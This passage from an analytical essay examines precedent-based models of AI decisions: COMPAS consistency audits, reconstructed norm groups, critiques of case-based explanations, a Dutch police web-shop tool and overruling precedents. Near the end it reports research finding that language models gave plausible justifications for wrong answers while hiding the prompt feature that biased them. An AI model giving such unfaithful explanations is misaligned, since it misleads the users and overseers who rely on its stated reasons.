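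They then used Z3 to find a case without a forced outcome, labeled it with the rule, and repeated this until no such case remained. The resulting case base is consistent and complete, with 19 landmarks. This method works only when somebody already has the rule or can ask an authority for each missing decision.

Interactions between facts cause less inconsistency in the tort data, which cover all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts that determine whether someone must pay damages under Dutch law. One of these facts helps establish liability under one condition but can defeat it under another, yet 98.6% of the cases are consistent.

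### Precedents for scores

The result model allows only two outcomes, so it cannot be used to assess COMPAS itself, which produces risk scores and then recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4. Van Woerkom and colleagues extended the model in 2023 to cover graded outcomes and layers of features.

When outcomes are graded, precedents set upper and lower bounds on new decisions. Suppose COMPAS gave a 30-year-old woman with 1 prior a risk score of 5, and a 20-year-old man with 4 priors an 8. A 25-year-old woman with 2 priors is at least as strong a case for high risk as the first person and no stronger than the second, so a consistent score for her would be between 5 and 8.

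Layers allow precedents to combine. Suppose someone with a general risk score of 5 and a violence score of 8 was assigned supervision level 3. A new defendant has a violence score of 9 but no general score yet. If another precedent forces a general score of at least 5, the two precedents together force a supervision level of at least 3. The COMPAS analyses tested each layer separately, so they did not need this feature.

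Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, applied the extended model to 11,671 assessments, covering scores for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court. The inputs were age, age at first arrest, sex, priors and whether the person had a partner. COMPAS first computes a *raw* score on a continuous scale, then converts it to a *decile* from 1 to 10 by ranking it against a reference population called a norm group. The deciles can be grouped into "low", "medium" and "high". Across these three score formats and three ways of setting directions, consistency ranged from 0% to 14%.

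Consistency is low partly because the measure is strict. An assessment fails if even one of the other 11,670 contradicts it, by however small a margin. Small reversals are most likely with raw scores, which rarely tie, and their consistency was at most 1%. The low-medium-high format had the highest consistency, at 14%.

Even so, the result is surprising, because Equivant describes the violence score as a weighted sum. Van Woerkom proved in 2025, in the conference paper *Formal Results on Case-Base Consistency* and in the thesis, that such a tool should be 100% consistent. The theorem covers every *generalised linear model*, which computes its output as

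$$\hat{y} = m\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big),$$

where the $\beta_i$ are fixed weights and $m$ is a function that always preserves order or always reverses it. Logistic regression is one example. If one person is at least as strong as another on every input, each term $\beta_i x_i$ is at least as large, so the sum is too, and $m$ cannot introduce a contradiction.

An outsider could use this to test a vendor's claim that a secret tool is a simple linear model. They would need only the inputs, the outputs and the direction of each input, not the weights. A result below 100% would refute the claim, but 100% would not prove it, since the age-and-priors rule is also fully consistent and is not a linear model.

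The test is inconclusive for COMPAS because the dataset lacks some of the tool's inputs. A 25-year-old may have a lower score than a 30-year-old with fewer priors because the older person has a worse drug problem, which COMPAS uses but the dataset doesn't include. Van Woerkom and colleagues think missing inputs are the most likely explanation for such scores.

This is plausible but has not been shown. The thesis repeated the analysis with a fuller dataset from Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, which has nine inputs for the general score and thirteen for the violence score, and the consistency of the raw scores was still 0%. Rudin and colleagues argue that COMPAS depends on age in a nonlinear way, which Equivant disputes. Nonlinearity alone would not explain the contradictions, because a curve that always falls with age preserves the order. Rudin and colleagues also found many people with long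 records and low scores. The thesis suggests that these outliers may cause much of the inconsistency, as the two extreme cases did in the reoffending data.

### Supervision levels and the puzzle of the deciles

The recommended supervision level is easier to test because it depends mainly on risk scores in the dataset. With directions set by hand, so that higher risk means closer supervision, van Woerkom and colleagues found that 84% of the levels were consistent when they used raw scores as inputs, and 100% when they used deciles. The figure for raw scores is 81% in the later thesis. With directions from linear regression, only 22% of the levels were consistent when deciles were used. The three risk scores probably overlap so much that the regression gave at least one of them a negative weight, which is another reason to have a person check the directions.

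The rise from 84% to 100% should be impossible, because van Woerkom's second theorem states that *binning* inputs (grouping their values into ordered ranges) can never increase consistency. If one person scores at least as high as another before the grouping, the same is true afterwards, so every contradiction remains. New ones can also appear, since grouping makes more cases comparable. The step from deciles to low, medium and high fits the theorem, since consistency falls from 100% to 72%.

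Two men in the dataset, aged 23 and 31, show what went wrong. Deciles are in brackets.

| | Failure to appear | General risk | Violence | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 19 (3) | 0.11 (8) | −1.21 (8) | 4 |
| Second man | 21 (3) | 0.14 (7) | −0.95 (9) | 3 |

The first man has lower raw scores on all three measures but receives closer supervision. The contradiction disappears in deciles because his general score of 0.11 became an 8, while the second man's 0.14 became a 7. Overall, only 23% of the general scores were converted to deciles in a way that preserved their order relative to everyone else's. The cut-offs in Equivant's own guide reproduced just 6% of the general deciles.

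In 2024, van Woerkom and colleagues called this an error in ProPublica's dataset, but mentioned other possible causes, including the use of several norm groups. Van Woerkom's thesis now attributes it to the norm groups. The test treats each assessment as a point and draws a line between any two whose conversions contradict each other. An algorithm then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. A single table of cut-offs could explain all the assessments that share a colour.

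The general and failure-to-appear scores each needed three colours, and the violence scores needed one. Some of the resulting groups were more than 99.5% male, even though the algorithm had no information about sex. This is good evidence that Equivant used separate norms for men. The exact groups are less certain, since some people would fit into more than one. For the general score, the two male groups have the same cut-offs, shifted by one decile, which would be odd for two independently chosen populations.

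The choice of norm group can change a person's risk category. With the reconstructed cut-offs, a raw general score of −0.5 falls in decile 4, 5 or 6, depending on the group. Decile 4 counts as "low" risk, while deciles 5 and 6 count as "medium". Many studies of COMPAS, including ProPublica's, compare people's deciles as if they were all on the same scale.

The norm groups also explain why the supervision levels are perfectly consistent when scores are measured in deciles. The method for computing the level in a manual for the New York version of COMPAS matches the levels in the Florida data. COMPAS therefore seems to apply a fixed rule to the deciles, and this last step always follows precedent. The first man is still supervised more closely than someone with higher raw scores on every measure. He could not discover the reason from his deciles, because Equivant does not publish its norm groups.

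## Is a justification from precedent enough to hold an AI system to account?

Holding an AI system to account means the people it affects can find out the reasons for a decision, dispute them and get mistakes corrected. AF-CBA gives them an argument for the decision, but that argument may have little to do with how the classifier reached it. Suppose a bank's classifier rejects a loan applicant mainly because of her postcode. The proponent cites an earlier rejected applicant from the same postcode, admits that the new applicant earns more, and claims that her larger debts offset this. She can dispute the claim about her debts, but her postcode never comes up, because the argument covers only the differences between the two applicants.

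### Rudin's objection

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, developers should use models that people can understand directly instead of trying to explain black boxes, whose workings people cannot follow. As *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* presents the argument, an explanation system is in effect a second classifier. It can replace the black box if it is as good, but if it is worse, it may lead users to reject correct predictions.

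Van Woerkom's thesis also reports Rudin's arguments that explanations of black boxes can mislead people and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Simple models have repeatedly predicted reoffending as accurately as complicated ones. Rudin helped extract the short rule about age and priors from the COMPAS data, and anyone it labels high risk can see which line applied to them. The thesis responds that Rudin's claims predate large language models, whose performance no interpretable model matches. That is a fair point about language tasks, but it doesn't justify a black box that scores people on half a dozen features, the kind of system AF-CBA was built for.

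Prakken and Ratsma reply that their method makes no predictions of its own, so it is not a second classifier. It only shows which assumptions a user would have to accept, and a user who rejects them has grounds to criticise the classifier. They add that we can find out which approach is right only by developing and testing each one.

This answers the argument about worse classifiers, but not the worry that explanations mislead. The proponent can nearly always win, whichever output the classifier gives, so an explanation's value depends on its list of assumptions. In the tests, most explanations were trivial and had no such list.

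Even when there is a list of assumptions, an objection to one of them may not apply to the classifier. Suppose a customer shows that one assumption is indefensible, for instance that being male makes up for a shorter membership. The classifier may never have relied on sex. The company could also switch to another precedent that is just as good by the method's standard and doesn't need that assumption. The objection would have force only if the company had said beforehand which precedents and compensations it accepts, and agreed that an output needing any others is unjustified. Van Woerkom's justification relation would allow such a commitment.

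Little is known about how people react to such explanations. Prakken and Ratsma cite a study suggesting that people may see decisions as less just when they are explained by comparison with past cases than when they are explained in other ways. They point out that the study did not measure understanding, so people may have judged the decisions more harshly because they understood them better. This is possible, and would count in the method's favour if the decisions really were unjust, but they offer no evidence for it. They are also concerned about length, because an explanation based on an example is only as clear as the example, and each mushroom in their data has 22 features.

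### Consistency as a measure of fairness

An audit of whether a system's decisions are consistent avoids some of these problems, because it makes no claim about how the system works inside. In his thesis, Van Woerkom proposes that *stare decisis*, formalized in this way, can serve as a concrete definition of fairness, though he says more research is needed to establish its usefulness. In support, he cites an example from Tripathi and colleagues in which a language model changed its answer on whether a law applied to a case when only details such as the person's name and religion changed. Van Woerkom argues that we find this shocking because we already believe like cases should be treated alike.

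The measure identifies cases in which someone with a stronger claim gets a worse result. Suppose a tool rates a 22-year-old with 3 priors as high risk and a 20-year-old with 4 priors as low risk, and they are otherwise the same. The 22-year-old can complain using only the two records, without knowing the tool's weights or proving that anyone meant to discriminate. This is an advantage when the vendor keeps the model secret. But the complaint may not help the 22-year-old, because the vendor can remove the contradiction by rating the 20-year-old as high risk too. That improves the consistency percentage as much as lowering the 22-year-old's rating would.

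A biased rule can also be perfectly consistent. The rule from the COMPAS data labels everyone aged 18 to 20 as high risk, including people with no priors, and the data it labels are 100% consistent. The rule may still be unfair, because people can't choose their age, even though age predicts reoffending well. The thesis notes that New York prohibits pretrial risk assessments based on age, so a tool could score 100% for consistency with a rule that is not allowed there.

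The percentage is also easy to inflate. One case can contradict another only if it is at least as strong on every feature, so describing the same decisions with an extra feature can remove contradictions but never add any. A vendor could improve its result by recording more about each person, even if the new information is irrelevant to the decision. An auditor should therefore fix the list of features before looking at the percentage.

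### Who answers for the directions?

The auditor must also decide which way each feature counts, and cannot do so from statistics alone. The COMPAS records include each defendant's race, which van Woerkom and colleagues left out of their consistency analysis. The thesis uses race to show what can go wrong when a program orders categories automatically. Ordering the groups by correlation with reoffending puts white defendants (34% of the data) lowest, as the least likely to reoffend, and Asian defendants (0.4%) a little over halfway up. Ordering them by the share of each group who reoffended puts Asian defendants lowest, at 28%, and white defendants a little over halfway up, at 40%.

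The choice of statistic changes which racial disparity the model allows. Under the first order, a high-risk rating for a white defendant forces the same rating for an otherwise identical Asian defendant, but not the other way round. Under the second order, the reverse is true. In both cases, an audit would count a racial disparity in one direction as consistent with precedent and report a disparity in the other direction as a contradiction.

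A better statistic would not remove this difficulty, which Van Woerkom presents as a technical weakness of correlation. If the auditor leaves the racial categories unordered, defendants of different races can never be compared, so no difference in treatment between them counts as a contradiction. If the auditor leaves race out, any two people who differ only in race must get the same rating. That seems the most defensible choice, but it misses indirect effects. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, its members will have more priors, and a tool that counts priors can treat them more harshly while remaining consistent.

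The reoffending analysis includes sex, and being male counts towards reoffending. An audit of risk ratings that used the same directions would not flag a tool that rated a man high and an otherwise identical woman low. There may be good reasons for this, since men do reoffend more often, but a regression coefficient is not itself a justification, so someone has to give those reasons and defend them.

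### Is the model too simple?

Some critics doubt that the result model describes legal precedent. Van Woerkom's thesis cites Trevor Bench-Capon among those who find it too simple, and Adam Rigoni and Horty himself among those who question how well it and its extension to dimensions fit common-law doctrine. The original version also leaves out amounts and intermediate findings, and assumes that every factor is known to be present or absent. The thesis tries to repair all three faults. It also argues that even if the models fail as accounts of common law, they can still be useful for modelling a fortiori reasoning in general.

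This answer is good enough for an audit but less convincing for AF-CBA, which borrows the form of a legal argument. When a lawyer cites a binding precedent, the court has a duty to follow it or explain why it does not apply. A rejected loan applicant has no such duty towards a row in the bank's training data, and if the model is not an account of legal precedent, comparing it to a court doesn't give that row any authority.

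### When precedent makes the decision

A justification from precedent also explains an output if the precedent itself produces that output. The Dutch police system for suspicious web shops works this way. Odekerken and Bex described its design in *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* (2020), and according to the thesis, the police now use it.

The police receive thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year. Many are about shops that did not deliver, some of which are honest shops let down by a delivery service. The program downloads a shop's pages and extracts features, which hand-written rules turn into factors. For instance, a secure connection counts in the shop's favour, and a fake hallmark logo counts against it. The program then compares the shop with earlier ones under the result model and outputs the advice "bona fide", "mala fide" or "undecided". A human analyst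 has to check the advice each time because a mala fide shop will be taken offline. The police also need reasons to give the registrar when they request a takedown.

Odekerken and Bex worry that analysts will come to rely too much on the advice, so the program shows what could change it. In their example, a shop seems bona fide because its Chamber of Commerce number exists and its VAT number is valid, as was true of an earlier bona fide shop. The program also shows that the advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which the analyst can check by making a payment. When the advice is "undecided", the analyst makes the decision and adds the shop to the case base. Adding it can't create a contradiction, because no precedent applied to it.

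Analysts often have to work with missing information. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) lets each feature have a set of possible values. An outcome is *stable* if the case base forces it whichever of those values turn out to be true. Suppose an earlier shop with few complaints and working safe payment was judged trustworthy. A new shop also has working safe payment, and the analyst knows only that it has few complaints or none. The precedent forces "trustworthy" either way, so the analyst doesn't need to investigate further. The program only has to check the combinations of values least favourable to the outcome, because if the case base forces the outcome for those, it does so for all the others.

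Now suppose that another shop has received complaints, but the analyst doesn't know how many, whether customers withdrew any of them, or whether the safe payment the shop advertises works. If it works and the complaints are few, the earlier shop forces the verdict "trustworthy". If it doesn't work and there were many complaints, some of them withdrawn, a second precedent forces "untrustworthy". Either verdict could therefore contradict a precedent, so the analyst has to find out more first, for example by trying to pay.

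If the payment works, the analyst may decide that this is enough and store the case with the number of complaints left open, so that the decision applies to any number. In effect, the analyst has recorded that the complaints did not matter, which is close to the kind of reason that Horty's reason model requires.

This is a better basis for accountability than AF-CBA. The program actually bases its advice on the earlier shop it cites, and a person decided each case that no precedent settled. Mistakes can still come from the extracted features, the hand-written rules or a bad precedent. Odekerken and Bex let the analyst correct a feature or add a missing factor, but they describe no way to overrule an earlier decision.

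### Overruling a bad precedent

Courts can overrule precedents, and researchers have recently tried to represent this in logic. Their work builds on the logic of classifiers by Liu and colleagues, which can also express which facts guarantee an output. In the trade-secret example, suppose the court found for the plaintiff because of the deception, although the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it. Then deception guarantees a win for the plaintiff in any case where the product is not open to reverse engineering, since reverse engineering is the only factor for the defendant that the court has not yet weighed against deception. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models could help analyse opaque programs that predict case outcomes, but their theory assumes that the precedents do not conflict.

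Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, dropped that assumption by adding the date of each decision and the court that made it. Their follow-up paper, *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), turns this into a full logic and gives a simple conflict:

| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | security measures | reverse engineering, disclosure | plaintiff |
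| Case 2 | security measures, deception | reverse engineering | defendant |
| Case 3 | security measures, deception | reverse engineering, disclosure | not yet decided |

Case 1 forces a win for the plaintiff in Case 3, and Case 2 forces a win for the defendant, so the facts alone cannot resolve the conflict. Suppose the High Court of England and Wales decided Case 1 and the UK Supreme Court later decided Case 2. The Supreme Court has then overruled Case 1, and the defendant wins Case 3. If instead the Supreme Court decided Case 1 and the High Court later decided Case 2, the High Court ignored a precedent that bound it. Lawyers call such a decision *per incuriam*, and it does not bind later courts, so the plaintiff wins Case 3.

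Di Florio and colleagues describe their framework as theoretical and hope that others will build verification algorithms on it. It would need data about which court made each decision, which most training sets lack. The rows in a table of telecom customers, for example, don't come from courts. An organisation could create a similar hierarchy by ranking its own decisions, so that a ruling by an appeals officer overrules the tool's earlier outputs and binds its later ones. That would give people a way to correct a bad precedent, which neither AF-CBA nor the consistency percentage provides.

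### Norms from cases, and language models

Horty has also worked on using precedent to guide machines. In a 2022 paper on "piecemeal knowledge acquisition", Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed using the reason model to build up a machine's norms from individual decisions, the way common law grows. Nobody would have to write a complete set of rules first.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a similar idea for AI models in general. Principles written in ordinary language are vague, so developers could give a model decided cases as fixed points that show what the principles mean. The paper's main reservation is that nobody can fully predict how a model will extrapolate from these cases to a new one. Horty's models can't predict what an AI model will do either, but they could help with part of the problem by identifying new cases in which only one answer is consistent with the old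 ones. Developers could then test the AI model on those cases. In one example from *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the generated cases differ from the original only in age. Such cases are ideal for an a fortiori test if everyone agrees which way age counts.

Language models work with text, but the result model needs factors or dimensions. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) evaluates language models on legal cases already represented as sets of factors. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) deals with cases that have not been coded this way. If a language model does the coding, someone also has to check how it read the facts.

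Language models might also make AF-CBA's dialogues unnecessary, since they can give reasons for an answer and respond to follow-up questions. Van Woerkom argues in his thesis that these reasons are often not the real ones. He cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave plausible arguments for wrong answers without mentioning the feature of the prompt that had biased them. He calls methods based on argumentation "inherently reliable and transparent". That is true of the steps in the argument, which anyone can check, but AF-CBA doesn't report the classifier's real reasons either, so it has no advantage on this point. Comparing the two would require finding the factors inside the model itself, the subject of *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), and checking whether the ones in the justification affected the output.
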